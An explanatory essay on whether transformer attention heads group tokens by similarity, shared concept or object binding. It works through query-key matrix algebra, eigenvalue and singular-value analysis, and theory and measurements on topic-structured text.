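# Attention as similarity-based grouping of tokens

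## What the grouping claim says

Attention carries information between the parts of an input in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. For each pair of parts, the network takes an inner product of two vectors, which governs how much information one part takes from the other. An inner product tends to be large when the two vectors point the same way, so many people interpret attention as grouping similar things. In this view, words about animals take information from other words about animals, and pieces of a car take information from other pieces of that car.

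One component of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, behaves almost exactly as this reading predicts. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* reports that when the model receives a shuffled list of colours, animals, moods and numbers, each word draws on other words of its own kind. For example, "cat" draws on "dog" and "horse", and "red" draws on "blue" and "green". The list has no grammar that could explain these links, and averaging out the information about word order barely changes them. But "cat" does not draw on itself or on a second "cat" elsewhere in the list, as it would if the component responded to likeness alone.

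### From vectors to weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image (a model that works on patches is a vision transformer). It keeps a vector for each token, called the token's representation, and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention heads, including the GPT-2 component, do part of this updating by mixing information between tokens. Each head has its own three learned linear maps. They turn a token's representation into a query, which stands for the token when it takes information from others; a key, which stands for it when others take information from it; and a value, which is the information it passes on.

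Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combine the three like this, with q, k and v for query, key and value:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m) / √dₖ)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of components in a query or key. Inner products spread more widely as dₖ grows, and dividing by √dₖ keeps them in a range where training still works. The exponential step, called the softmax, makes every weight positive and each token's weights add up to 1. The weight of "cat" must therefore go somewhere even when the shuffled list contains no other animal, and in that case it goes to the marker at the start of the sequence.

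One token attends to another when this weight is high. The sums for token i run over the whole input in an encoder model, but only over token i and the tokens before it in a decoder model such as GPT-2. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer, and adds their combined output to the token's representation.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrite the score to make heads easier to study. They multiply the query and key maps into one query-key matrix, W, so that the score of a token x attending to a token y is xᵀWy. Just as important for the grouping claim, they observe that W determines where a head attends, while the value and output maps determine what it carries over, and that the two can vary independently.

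A small example shows why the idea of grouping is appealing. Three tokens have the representations a = (2, 0), b = (1.5, 0.5) and c = (0, 2). All three maps are the identity, so each vector serves as its own query, key and value, and the scaling by √dₖ is left out. The scores of a are a·a = 4, a·b = 3 and a·c = 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 75.7, gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Token a attends almost entirely to itself and its near neighbour b, and very little to c.

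The output for a is the weighted average of the three vectors, about (1.84, 0.16). The same arithmetic gives (1.67, 0.33) for b. The two vectors started 0.71 apart, and their outputs are only 0.24 apart. The vector c puts 0.94 of its weight on itself and hardly moves. In this toy case, one step of attention groups a and b and moves them closer together. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that a head performs a step of mean-shift clustering, a procedure that moves points toward the average of their neighbours.

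Even here, the score is not quite a measure of similarity. The scores of b are 3, 2.5 and 1, so b attends more to a (0.57) than to itself (0.35), though no vector is more similar to b than b itself. This happens because a is longer, and an inner product grows with length as well as with agreement in direction. In a trained head, the query and key maps also differ, so the score of x for y may be high even if the score of y for x is not.

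### Three claims under one name

Descriptions of attention as grouping make at least three different claims, each more ambitious than the last.

The similarity claim is that attention between two tokens rises with the similarity of their representations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reading Images Like Texts* that scaled dot-product attention is related to cosine similarity and so gives more attention to similar tokens. They compare this with the Gestalt principle of similarity, which is people's tendency to see elements of similar shape, colour or size as belonging together.

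The concept claim is that attention rises when two tokens share a latent concept, meaning an unobserved property such as a topic or category. "Cat" and "dog" differ in spelling and meaning, but they are grouped together because both are animals. The GPT-2 head supports this claim, at least for that one head, but fits poorly with the similarity claim because "cat" does not attend to "cat".

The binding claim is that attention links the tokens of one individual thing, such as a particular car, rather than the tokens of cars in general. The indirect evidence for this comes mostly from vision. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's frozen representations, can often detect whether two image patches belong to the same object.

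The difference between the claims shows up in a photograph of two identical red cars parked on the same street. Suppose a vision transformer processes the photograph, and one patch shows the door of the left-hand car. Three other patches matter here, including one that shows a red postbox.

| Patch compared with the left car's door | Looks similar | Part of a car | Part of the same car |
|---|---|---|---|
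| Door of the right car | yes | yes | no |
| Tyre of the left car | no | yes | yes |
| Red postbox on the pavement | yes | no | no |

If attention follows visual likeness, the left door attends to the right door and the postbox but attends little to its own tyre. If attention follows the category "car", the left door attends about equally to the right door and the tyre, and less to the postbox. Only a head that binds would attend to the tyre and not to the right door. In an image of a single car on an empty road, attention would form a blob over the car in all three cases, so a researcher could report any of the three claims as confirmed.

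One reply in defense of the similarity claim is that it concerns representations, which can contain much more than a patch's appearance. They normally contain its position. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that location is often what distinguishes objects that share all their other features, as the two cars do. If the representations of the left car's patches all carried some mark meaning "left car", and if the head's maps picked out that mark, attention by similarity would bind the car correctly.

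The reply is sound, but it doesn't explain how the door and the tyre get the same mark, which has to happen before attention can use it. Raw position is a poor basis for the mark, since one car's tyre may be closer to the next car's bumper than to its own car's far headlight. Measurements suggest that real models end up with a mixture of signals. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (October 2026) finds that the same-object signal in vision transformers fades with the distance between patches, except for a weaker part that tracks the object's class.

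### Where the reading comes from

The term "binding" predates the transformer. In the visual cortex, separate populations of neurons respond to colour, orientation and motion, and neuroscientists have long asked how the brain keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) applies the question to machine learning. It defines the binding problem as the inability of neural networks to flexibly combine information from across the network as the situation demands, and argues that this inability causes much of their failure to generalise as people do.

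The simplest illustration is a scene with a red apple and a green pear. A network with one unit for each colour and one for each fruit responds with "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" all active. A green apple and a red pear would produce exactly the same activity, so the network detects every feature correctly but does not represent which colour belongs to which fruit.

Huang and colleagues have since given this a precise form. Let F record which features a scene contains, O which objects it contains, and Z the model's representation of it. Binding information is the mutual information I(O; Z), that is, the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the objects. To find what the representation adds beyond the features, they condition on F and show that

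I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

In the fruit example, suppose the two scenes are equally likely. Both have the same features, so the features give no information about which scene it is, and specifying which fruit has which colour takes one bit. A representation that holds only the list of features scores zero, while one that distinguishes the scenes scores one. The score does not depend on whether the model uses attention. A model might score one bit through its attention heads or some other mechanism, so a high score cannot by itself support the binding claim.

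Greff and colleagues also explain why sorting by category falls short. They note that a network with a separate store for each category of object cannot represent two objects of the same category at once. A head that attended by category would have the same problem in the street with two cars. Their other example is the fairground game in which a ball lies under one of three identical cups. To follow the ball, an observer has to track each cup individually.

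One family of proposed solutions does use a special kind of similarity. According to an old hypothesis in neuroscience, neurons mark features as belonging together by firing at the same moment. *Binding Dynamics in Rotating Features* (Löwe, Locatello and Welling, 2024) uses an artificial version of this. Each feature in the network is a small vector whose length represents how strongly the feature is present and whose direction represents the object it belongs to. Features that point the same way influence one another, and the network weakens the connections between features that don't. On photographs, the network separated objects clearly better than a division into plain rectangles did, but only with this alignment step.

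Löwe and colleagues then compare their network with attention, observing that queries and keys also measure alignment and that the softmax also lets aligned tokens interact while suppressing the others. They list three ways in which attention is less precise: it compares whole tokens rather than single features; it compares linear projections of the inputs rather than the inputs themselves; and its inner product depends on length as well as direction, as the example of a and b above showed. Another difference seems more important for the grouping claim. Their network reserves direction for marking objects, whereas a standard transformer reserves no part of a query or key for that job. The comparison therefore makes binding by attention conceivable but doesn't show that it happens. Whether a head aligns tokens by object, by category or by something else depends on what it has learned.

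Most people, however, probably meet the idea in a textbook rather than in the literature on binding. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) first teach a simplified attention with no maps, as in the three-vector example, and tell students that a larger score means more similar vectors. They introduce queries and keys a page later and keep the word "similarity", though the two vectors now come from different maps. The word does not fit their opening illustration very well. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the token "it" attends to "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun might refer to either, though it is not much like either noun. Vaswani and colleagues had used the more neutral term "compatibility function", which covers matching, where a key carries a feature that fits the query whether or not the two tokens are alike.

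"Binding" has a second meaning in this literature. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats keys as roles, such as the subject of a sentence, and values as the fillers of those roles, so that a query retrieves whatever fills the role it specifies. Binding in this sense means assigning a value to a variable, and it doesn't require the tokens to resemble each other.

### Four tests

Pictures of attention cannot settle which of the claims holds for a given head. Four questions can, if researchers put them separately.

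1. Does the score track similarity? This calls for a comparison between the scores and the similarity of the representations before the head's maps act on them. The answer can be a flat no. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for which a country and its own cities have similar representations, and yet the maps reverse the relation. Given a list of cities, the country's name attends most to the foreign one.

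2. Does a shared concept explain the attention? Tokens of one category usually have similar representations as well, so a high weight between "cat" and "dog" fits both the similarity claim and the concept claim. To separate them, researchers need pairs that are equally similar but differ in category, or the reverse, as with the postbox and the tyre. The binding claim needs one more control, namely two individuals of the same kind.

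3. Does intervening on the concept move the attention? An intervention changes part of a model's internal state to see what follows from it. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, another paper of October 2026, shows why correlation is not enough. In an image model trained to fill in missing regions, one head attends from a piece of a broken line to distant pieces that continue it, just as a grouping mechanism would. The paper itself warns that the map can't distinguish the grouping of a contour from mere sensitivity to shared orientation and appearance, nor show that the head causes the model to complete the line. Changing the concept while holding the appearance fixed would help to tell them apart.

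4. Do the outputs of grouped tokens come to share the concept? In the three-vector example they did, because each token passed on its own representation unchanged. A trained head may attend within a category and carry over something unrelated to it, since the value map is free to discard whatever drew the tokens together. Li and colleagues have evidence of the right kind of outcome. They translated the patch representations of an image model into words, layer by layer, and saw local descriptions such as "fur" give way to the name of the whole object, "bear". They credit attention between similar patches with this change, but by analogy with human perception; the experiment tracks the representations and does not isolate what any head contributed to them.

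## When an attention score measures similarity

The query-key matrix W comes from a short calculation. If the query map is the matrix Q and the key map is the matrix K, the score of x attending to y is

(Qx) · (Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy = xᵀWy, where W = QᵀK.

A rule like this is a bilinear form, the sum of xᵢWᵢⱼyⱼ over every pair of coordinates. The entry Wᵢⱼ sets how much the score rises when the attending token has a lot of coordinate i and the other token has a lot of coordinate j. Since i and j can be different coordinates, a large entry can link "is a verb" to "is a noun" as easily as "is a noun" to "is a noun".

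In GPT-2 small, a representation has 768 coordinates and a query or key has 64. W is therefore a 768-by-768 matrix, but the score depends on at most 64 independent directions in each token's representation. Many models add a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. *Beyond Components* (2025) includes these biases in a slightly larger W by adding a constant coordinate to each representation. Models with rotary position encoding in effect have a different W for each distance between two tokens, and the algebra below applies to each W.

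*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) describes W as an alternative metric on the space of representations. This suggests that a head measures similarity in its own way, though whether it does depends on W.

### What a true inner product requires

An ordinary inner product is symmetric, so x·y equals y·x, and a vector's product with itself is never negative. The score xᵀWy is symmetric only if the matrix W is symmetric. A symmetric W gives every vector a nonnegative score with itself only if it has no negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of W is a vector that W only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A unit eigenvector e with eigenvalue λ has a score of λ with itself, so if λ is negative, two tokens that both point along e get a negative score with each other.

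If W passes both conditions, a single matrix A exists with W = AᵀA, and the score becomes (Ax)·(Ay). The head then behaves as if its query and key maps were one and the same. (Directions with an eigenvalue of zero drop out, so this is an inner product of whatever part of the representations the head uses.)

To see how far a head departs from this, we can split W into a symmetric part S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part T = (W − Wᵀ)/2. S contributes equally to the scores from x to y and from y to x, while T contributes the same amount to each with opposite signs. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) therefore assigns S to mutual attention and T to the direction of attention. A token's score with itself, or with an exact copy of itself, comes from S alone. This is because xᵀTx is a number and equals its own transpose, xᵀTᵀx, which is −xᵀTx, so it must be zero.

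The symmetric part of a real head practically always has negative eigenvalues, and an identity shows why:

xᵀSx = (Qx) · (Kx) = ¼|Qx + Kx|² − ¼|Qx − Kx|².

If queries and keys have n coordinates, the first term contributes n positive squares and the second n negative ones. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) proves that S has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues whenever Q and K together respond to 2n independent directions. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads from fourteen language models, and all of them fit this pattern, so none computes a true inner product of representations.

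The result also corrects an earlier explanation of the GPT-2 head in which "cat" attends to "dog" but not to "cat". *The Self-Hating Attention Head* linked this behaviour to 33 of 64 eigenvalues being negative. O'Desky points out that this count covers only the 64 largest eigenvalues. The head has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, of which 64 are negative, the same as any other head in GPT-2 small.

The size of the negative eigenvalues thus reflects what a head has learned, but their number does not. In the identity, the negative term grows as the query and key maps diverge and vanishes if they coincide. By O'Desky's measure, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57% of the heads, the two roughly balance in 29%, and the negative ones dominate in 14%. The share of mainly positive heads ranges from 19% in a small Pythia model to 79% in a small OPT model. A tendency to score similar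 tokens higher is therefore common but limited. These figures also weight all directions equally, although the tokens of real text may fall mostly along a few of them.

### Cat, dog and red

A small example shows what these quantities do to attention. Let a representation have three coordinates: how much the token is an animal, how much it is a colour, and which animal it is. Then

cat = (1, 0, 1), dog = (1, 0, −1), red = (0, 1, 0).

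The table gives the scores under four choices of W. The first two are diagonal matrices, so each coordinate interacts only with itself. The other two each have two nonzero entries, which link the animal coordinate to the colour coordinate.

| W | cat to cat | cat to dog | cat to red | red to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| diag(2, 2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric link: animal to colour 2, colour to animal 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
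| Skew link: animal to colour 2, colour to animal −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The first matrix defines a true inner product, and "cat" attends mostly to itself, then to "dog". Without the scaling by √dₖ, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. But even this head's scores differ from the plain inner products of the representations. The plain inner product of "cat" with "dog" is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as with "red". "Dog" scores higher than "red" only because W counts the shared category twice as heavily as the difference between the animals.

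In the second matrix, one sign has changed. The score for "cat" still rises by 2 when the other token is an animal, but it now falls by 1 if that animal is the same and rises by 1 if it is different. The weights of "cat" and "dog" swap, so the head still groups by category but gives the token itself, and any other "cat" in the text, less weight than other animals. The GPT-2 head has this pattern, which requires one negative eigenvalue of moderate size. A head can therefore satisfy the concept claim because it violates the similarity claim along one direction.

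The third matrix is symmetric but doesn't measure similarity. Animal and colour tokens attend to each other, while "cat" does not attend to "dog". The matrix has eigenvalues 2, −2 and 0, so it fails the condition on eigenvalues. That condition matters as much as symmetry, because two tokens can attend to each other equally and have nothing in common.

Under the fourth matrix, which is purely skew, animals have positive scores with colours, and colours have negative scores with animals. Adding it to the second matrix gives "cat" a score of 1 with itself, 3 with "dog" and 2 with "red". The score with itself hasn't changed, because a skew matrix gives every token a score of zero with itself, but the score with "red" is now closer to the score with "dog".

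### Which direction looks for which

Eigenvalues of S leave out the skew part. Singular value decomposition handles W whole, by writing it as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is positive. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and the same is true of the v vectors. The score becomes the sum of σₖ(x·uₖ)(vₖ·y), so a component contributes a lot when the attending token x points along uₖ and the other token y points along vₖ. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this decomposition to image models and separates cases where the paired directions carry a patch's position from cases where they carry its content.

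The cosine between uₖ and vₖ shows whether a component matches tokens by similarity. When the cosine is 1, the component raises the score from a token with some feature to tokens with the same feature. When it is 0, the component raises the score to tokens with an unrelated feature, and when it is −1, to tokens with the opposite feature. The matrix diag(2, 2, −1) has two components with cosine 1, from animal to animal and from colour to colour, and one with cosine −1, for which animal it is. Both components of the skew matrix have cosine 0. Pan, Philip and colleagues use the decomposition in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* to compare attention to similar and dissimilar image patches.

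When W has a single component with strength σ and cosine c, O'Desky's calculation gives S the eigenvalues σ(1 + c)/2 and −σ(1 − c)/2. Only the positive eigenvalue remains when c is 1, and only the negative one when c is −1. When c is 0, the two eigenvalues are equal in size, and the skew part is as large as the symmetric part.

The cosine of a single component can mislead when several components have the same strength, because the decomposition is then not unique. For example, the symmetric link between animals and colours has two equally valid decompositions. One gives two components with cosine 0, and the other gives one with cosine 1 (animal plus colour) and one with cosine −1 (animal minus colour). The sum over components of σₖ times the cosine is the same for both, in this case zero. This sum equals the sum of W's diagonal entries and the sum of its eigenvalues. If representations spread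 evenly in all directions, it is also proportional to the average score of a token with itself.

Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the whole query-key product, and take mostly positive ones as a sign that a head matches like with like. When discussing the same test for copying, they warn that eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, which allows odd cases. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −4) and (0, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the vector (1, 1) scores 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 with itself. The problem shows up in the matrix's symmetric part, which has a negative eigenvalue.

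### Length and competition

A score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of the query multiplies all of a token's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention more concentrated or more even. The length of the key varies among the candidates, so a long key can get the highest score without being the most similar, as when b attended more to the longer a than to itself in the three-vector example. Most models normalise representations before a head uses them, which evens out the lengths of x and y, but the keys can still differ in length.

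Biases can favour a key for reasons unrelated to the query. If the model adds a constant vector a to each query and b to each key, the score becomes

xᵀWy + (Qx)·b + a·(Ky) + a·b.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every candidate y, so the softmax cancels them. The third term depends on y alone and raises the scores of some keys no matter which token is attending. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues found such effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Some heads generally tend to attend to names. Others tend to attend to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and do so more strongly when the context calls for an answer. A researcher who saw only that names attend to names in a head of the first kind might wrongly conclude that the head compares them.

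The softmax then converts a token's scores into weights, each of which depends on all of those scores. Saponati and colleagues prove that it preserves the order of the scores, but the weights depend on the gaps between the scores. With a score of 3, "dog" received a weight of 0.84 when the other tokens scored 1 and 0. If there were instead ten other tokens that also scored 3, its weight would be 0.09. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers cannot compare raw scores between different attending tokens. Adding 5 to every score of one token, for example, changes none of its weights.

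A position may receive high attention because something lowered the scores of the others. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) therefore analyses "relative attention", a token's score minus the average score of its competitors. Relative attention is above zero whenever the token receives more than an equal share of the weight. Kamath and colleagues analyse the scores themselves, and concede that their method does not directly explain the weights.

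### Is the claim empty?

An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, but these come from separate maps, so the score need not measure similarity between tokens. If the tokens have linearly independent representations, and queries and keys have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens, Q and K can be chosen to produce any table of scores. For example, "cat" could score 7 with "red" while "red" scores −7 with "cat". Calling attention inner-product similarity therefore places no restriction on the scores unless the two maps agree.

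One could answer the objection by treating similarity as the basic case and separate maps as a refinement. Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, starts from a symmetric table of how often words occur near each other and presents the separate query and key maps as its natural extension to directional relations. But such a table records association, not likeness. In Mehta's own example, "bank" scores 6 with "loan" and 4 with "river", and every word scores 0 with itself. The eigenvalues of a symmetric table with zeros along its diagonal sum to zero, so some must be negative unless every entry is zero. Mehta's table therefore fails the test for an inner product even before the separate maps are added.

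The objection succeeds, then, against the claim that scores measure the similarity of representations as such. A weaker claim survives it: two different maps can extract the same latent variable from two tokens that are otherwise unlike. Suppose the attending token encodes a latent value z as x = Bz, and the other token encodes its value z′ as y = Az′. The score is then

xᵀWy = zᵀ(BᵀWA)z′.

If training makes BᵀWA close to the identity matrix, the score is close to z·z′, the inner product of the latent values, even if x and y are perpendicular.

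In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single attention head sixteen tokens, each carrying two latent codes and a label, and a "selector" token carrying the codes of one of the sixteen. The head had to find the matching token and report its label. They encoded the codes with one pair of random matrices for the sixteen tokens and another, independent pair for the selector, so the selector had no systematic resemblance to its target. The trained head was still right 99% of the time in most settings.

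Lee and colleagues then looked for the directions in which the head compared each of the two codes. Holding the other code fixed, they multiplied many queries with keys that carried the same code and with keys that carried a different one, then took the difference between the two averages. In the resulting directions, queries and keys with the same code clustered together. When the researchers swapped both codes between the keys of two tokens, all the attention moved from one token to the other. Swapping the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

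Large language models seem to use the same method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", it predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues broke down the attention scores behind this prediction into contributions from pairs of features, where a feature is a direction in the representation with a recognisable meaning. One strong contribution pairs "Mary" on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side. The representations of the second "Mary" and of "Sue" both encode "Mary", the first as the token itself and the second as the token before. Another contribution to the same score pairs a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle with itself, so the score combines matching between different features with likeness.

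### What matching predicts

The weaker claim can also be empty, because a researcher can always invent a latent variable after seeing the result. In a small model, Franco and colleagues trained a head to attend whenever the query token had one feature and the key token had another, unrelated feature. The head learned the link, and its strongest left and right singular vectors aligned with the two features. Saying that both tokens share the property of belonging to this pair would only restate the result. The claim has content if the researcher names the variable beforehand, the variable takes several values, and it explains many pairs.

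It then predicts an interaction. Take two values, such as animal and colour, and compute

D = s(animal, animal) + s(colour, colour) − s(animal, colour) − s(colour, animal),

where s is the score from a query with the first value to a key with the second. Anything that depends on the query alone or on the key alone cancels, including a general preference for names. Matching predicts that D is positive. With (1, 0, 0) for animal and (0, 1, 0) for colour, both diagonal matrices in the table give D = 4, the skew link gives 0 and the symmetric link gives −4. When queries and keys encode the values in the same way, D is simply the score of the difference vector, animal minus colour, with itself. It therefore depends only on the symmetric part of W.

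A second prediction is that if a researcher changes a key's value and nothing else in the key, attention should follow the value, and tokens with the same value should be roughly interchangeable. The claim fails for a given head if D is zero or negative, if the same keys get the most attention regardless of the query, or if swapping values changes attention no more than swapping random directions does.

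Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. In some of the heads it uses, "yellow" raises the score with "banana" and "red" lowers it. Suppressing a "yellow" feature on the query side and adding a "red" one, both in these heads and in others with the opposite preference, changed the model's answer from yes to no. This evidence covers only one fruit, and a head that matched fruits with their colours would also have to prefer "red" for a cherry. The same heads also distinguish correct from incorrect sums, and the eigenvalues of their W tend to be positive, which suggests they do something more general.

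Lee and colleagues came closer to a full test in the language model Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They gave it lists that mixed fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, followed by a request for one category, and studied the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items. The attending token was the last one in the prompt, which was not itself a fruit or an animal. Each category corresponded to a single direction, and queries for a category aligned with the keys of its members once the researchers set aside a large overall difference between queries and keys. Swapping two keys' components along the five category directions moved attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping their components along five random directions did.

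Some of the attention did not move, so these heads compare more than category. Lee and colleagues picked the heads for their selectivity, so the result doesn't show how common such heads are. The last token of the prompt only carries a request for fruit, so its attention to "apple" matches the two tokens without grouping them, unlike the attention between "cat" and "dog" in GPT-2.

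## What training pushes attention scores toward

Separate query and key maps can produce almost any table of scores, so whether a head groups tokens depends on training rather than on the head's design. Training starts from random maps and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. A head will come to group tokens if grouping improves the predictions, which depends on what the model has to predict and what information the head takes from the tokens it attends to.

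### Documents made of topics

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, proved that training can favour attention between words on the same topic. They worked with artificial documents, in which every word has a known topic. Their recipe is a simplified version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical model of text in which each document mixes a few topics. There are T topics with v words each, and no word belongs to two topics. Each document comes about in two steps:

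1. Choose τ different topics at random.
2. For each position in the document, choose one of these τ topics at random, and then one of its v words at random.

If one topic contains "frog", "toad" and "lizard" and another contains "Mozart" and "Schubert", a document about both topics might begin "frog Schubert lizard lizard Mozart". The document has no grammar, and its word order has no meaning.

Like BERT, an encoder model that Google released in 2018, the model learns to restore missing words. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the positions in a document. It replaces the word with a blank token at 80% of these positions, puts in a random word at 10%, and leaves the word unchanged at the remaining 10%. BERT has to predict the original word at every picked position.

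Li and colleagues use a model with a single attention head and little else. Each word enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The model's prediction at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector of the word at position j. The value matrix V has a row and a column for every word, and its entry for "toad" and "frog" sets how much attention to "frog" adds to the prediction of "toad".

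In this argument, training has two stages because V learns faster than the query and key maps at first. All three start near zero. The first changes to the key map are proportional to the query map and vice versa, so both grow slowly while they are small. Changes to V depend instead on the attention weights, which add up to 1 from the start. In one set of runs, the query and key maps stayed close to zero for about 400 steps while V grew, and only then began to grow. A four-layer model trained on Wikipedia showed a rougher version of the same pattern. Li and colleagues note, however, that the two stages are not usually visible with common default settings.

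In the first stage, every word attends equally to the whole document. Li and colleagues prove that if training slightly penalises large entries, the best V has a block for each topic. All entries that link words of the same topic have one value, which is higher than the value shared by all entries that link words of different topics. With BERT's percentages and ten words per topic, the gap between the two values is about 0.12. Each "frog" in the document therefore raises the predictions of "frog", "toad" and "lizard" equally, and the average over the document indicates which topics are present.

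The second stage keeps this V fixed and minimizes the loss over the attention weights. Suppose the procedure has picked a position that shows "frog", which is also the original word. If the document has three topics and attention is uniform, animal words receive a third of the weight. If each animal word instead receives γ times as much weight as each non-animal word, the animal words' share rises to γ/(γ + 2). For γ = 10 this share is 0.83, which moves the prediction strongly toward animals, the correct topic.

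The word "frog" might also be a random replacement in a document about music and mathematics, in which case any other animal words would be random replacements too. There are few of them, so a moderate preference for animal words does little harm, but an extreme one would put most of the weight on these replacements. The best γ therefore lies between two limits, and the lower limit rises with the number of topics in the document.

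A blank token has no topic, so a topic preference can't apply at these positions. The proof therefore measures the loss only at picked positions that still show a word. With BERT's percentages, these make up 3% of the text, and the whole push toward grouping comes from them.

### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues distinguish three attention weights: to another copy of the same word, to a different word of the same topic, and to a word of a different topic. Let β be the first of these divided by the last, and α the second divided by the last. The theorem says that the lowest loss requires

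λ₁(τ − 1) < ((v − 1)/v) α + (1/v) β < λ₂T.

The middle expression is the γ of the example, averaged over the v words of a topic, including the word itself. With BERT's percentages, λ₁ is about 0.58 and λ₂ about 5,900, so the upper limit is very loose. Once a document has enough topics, the lower limit exceeds 1, which means that a word's average attention to the words of its own topic, including itself, is higher than its attention to words of other topics.

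The theorem does not determine α and β separately, because a V made of uniform blocks treats "frog" and "toad" alike. With ten words per topic, an average of 10 could come from α = β = 10. It could also come from β = 100 and α = 0, where a word attends to copies of itself and ignores the rest of its topic, or from β = 0 and α of about 11, which resembles the GPT-2 head in which "cat" attends to "dog" but not to "cat". All three have the same loss, so training on this task does not favor similarity over shared category.

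Because the word vectors are one-hot, any two different words have an inner product of zero, so "frog" is no more similar to "toad" than to "algebra". The topic preference must come entirely from W, the query-key matrix, which here works as a table with an entry for each pair of words. The theorem therefore supports the concept claim in a setting where similarity between representations can't explain the preference. However, such a table can't extend to new words, so learning to link "frog" and "toad" this way doesn't teach a head to link either one to "newt".

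Real models learn their word vectors, and Li and colleagues show that these vectors can also encode topics. When attention stays uniform and only the word vectors are trained, the best vectors have larger inner products for words in the same topic than for words in different topics, and the loss is only slightly higher than in a fully trained model. The loss is also only slightly higher when only V is trained. A model can therefore lower its loss on such documents by learning topics, but it hardly needs attention to group tokens by topic.

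The proof also relies on conditions that ordinary text doesn't meet. Li and colleagues call it crucial that topics share no words. A word like "bank" belongs with both rivers and money, so the blocks in V would overlap and "same topic" would no longer have a clear meaning. The proof also assumes infinitely long documents in which every word of a chosen topic appears in exactly its expected proportion. A head that gives animal words higher scores therefore always has every animal word to attend to. In a sentence with only one animal word, the only one available would be the word itself. The number of topics in a document also has to grow without limit, while its share of all topics shrinks toward zero.

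The shape of V is perhaps the most revealing condition. Without the penalty on large entries, many matrices are equally good in the first stage. One of them is diagonal, so attention to a word adds only to the prediction of that same word. If "frog" is the right answer, attention to "toad" then makes the prediction worse. Li and colleagues prove that the best attention in this case goes mainly to copies of the same word. With ten words per topic, a different word from the same topic receives less than 13% of the weight of a copy.

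In trained models with a nearly diagonal V, a copy of the same word received an average attention weight of 0.092, a different word of the same topic 0.0018, and a word of another topic 0.0026. Related words received less attention than unrelated ones, even though the documents were generated the same way. Where a head attends and what it takes from those tokens can vary independently in principle, but training links them because how useful it is to attend to a token depends on what the head will take from it.

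### Measurements on artificial text and Wikipedia

To test the theorem under looser conditions, Li and colleagues trained all the attention matrices together on documents of 100 to 150 words. There were ten topics of ten words each, and most documents contained two to four topics. In the models whose V was close to uniform blocks, words gave an average attention weight of 0.010 to 0.012 to a different word from the same topic and 0.006 to 0.007 to a word from another topic. The ratio of the first weight to the second was between 1.4 and 1.7 in all five training settings.

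Attention to copies of the same word varied much more, from 0.0045 to 0.014. Li and colleagues describe it as the largest of the three weights in most settings, but by their averages it is the largest in only one of the five. In another setting, copies received less attention than unrelated words. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not specify how much attention copies receive.

They then studied language models that other groups had trained. They fitted 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, removed common function words, kept only the most typical words of each topic and assigned each word to one topic. They also corrected for sentence length, because longer sentences spread their attention over more tokens and tend to contain more topics. The table shows their results for the strictest selection of words. A value of 1 means the topic makes no difference.

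| Model | Attention: same topic ÷ different topic | Cosine similarity of word vectors: same topic ÷ different topic |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| ALBERT | 1.33 | 5.64 |
| BART | 1.35 | 2.80 |
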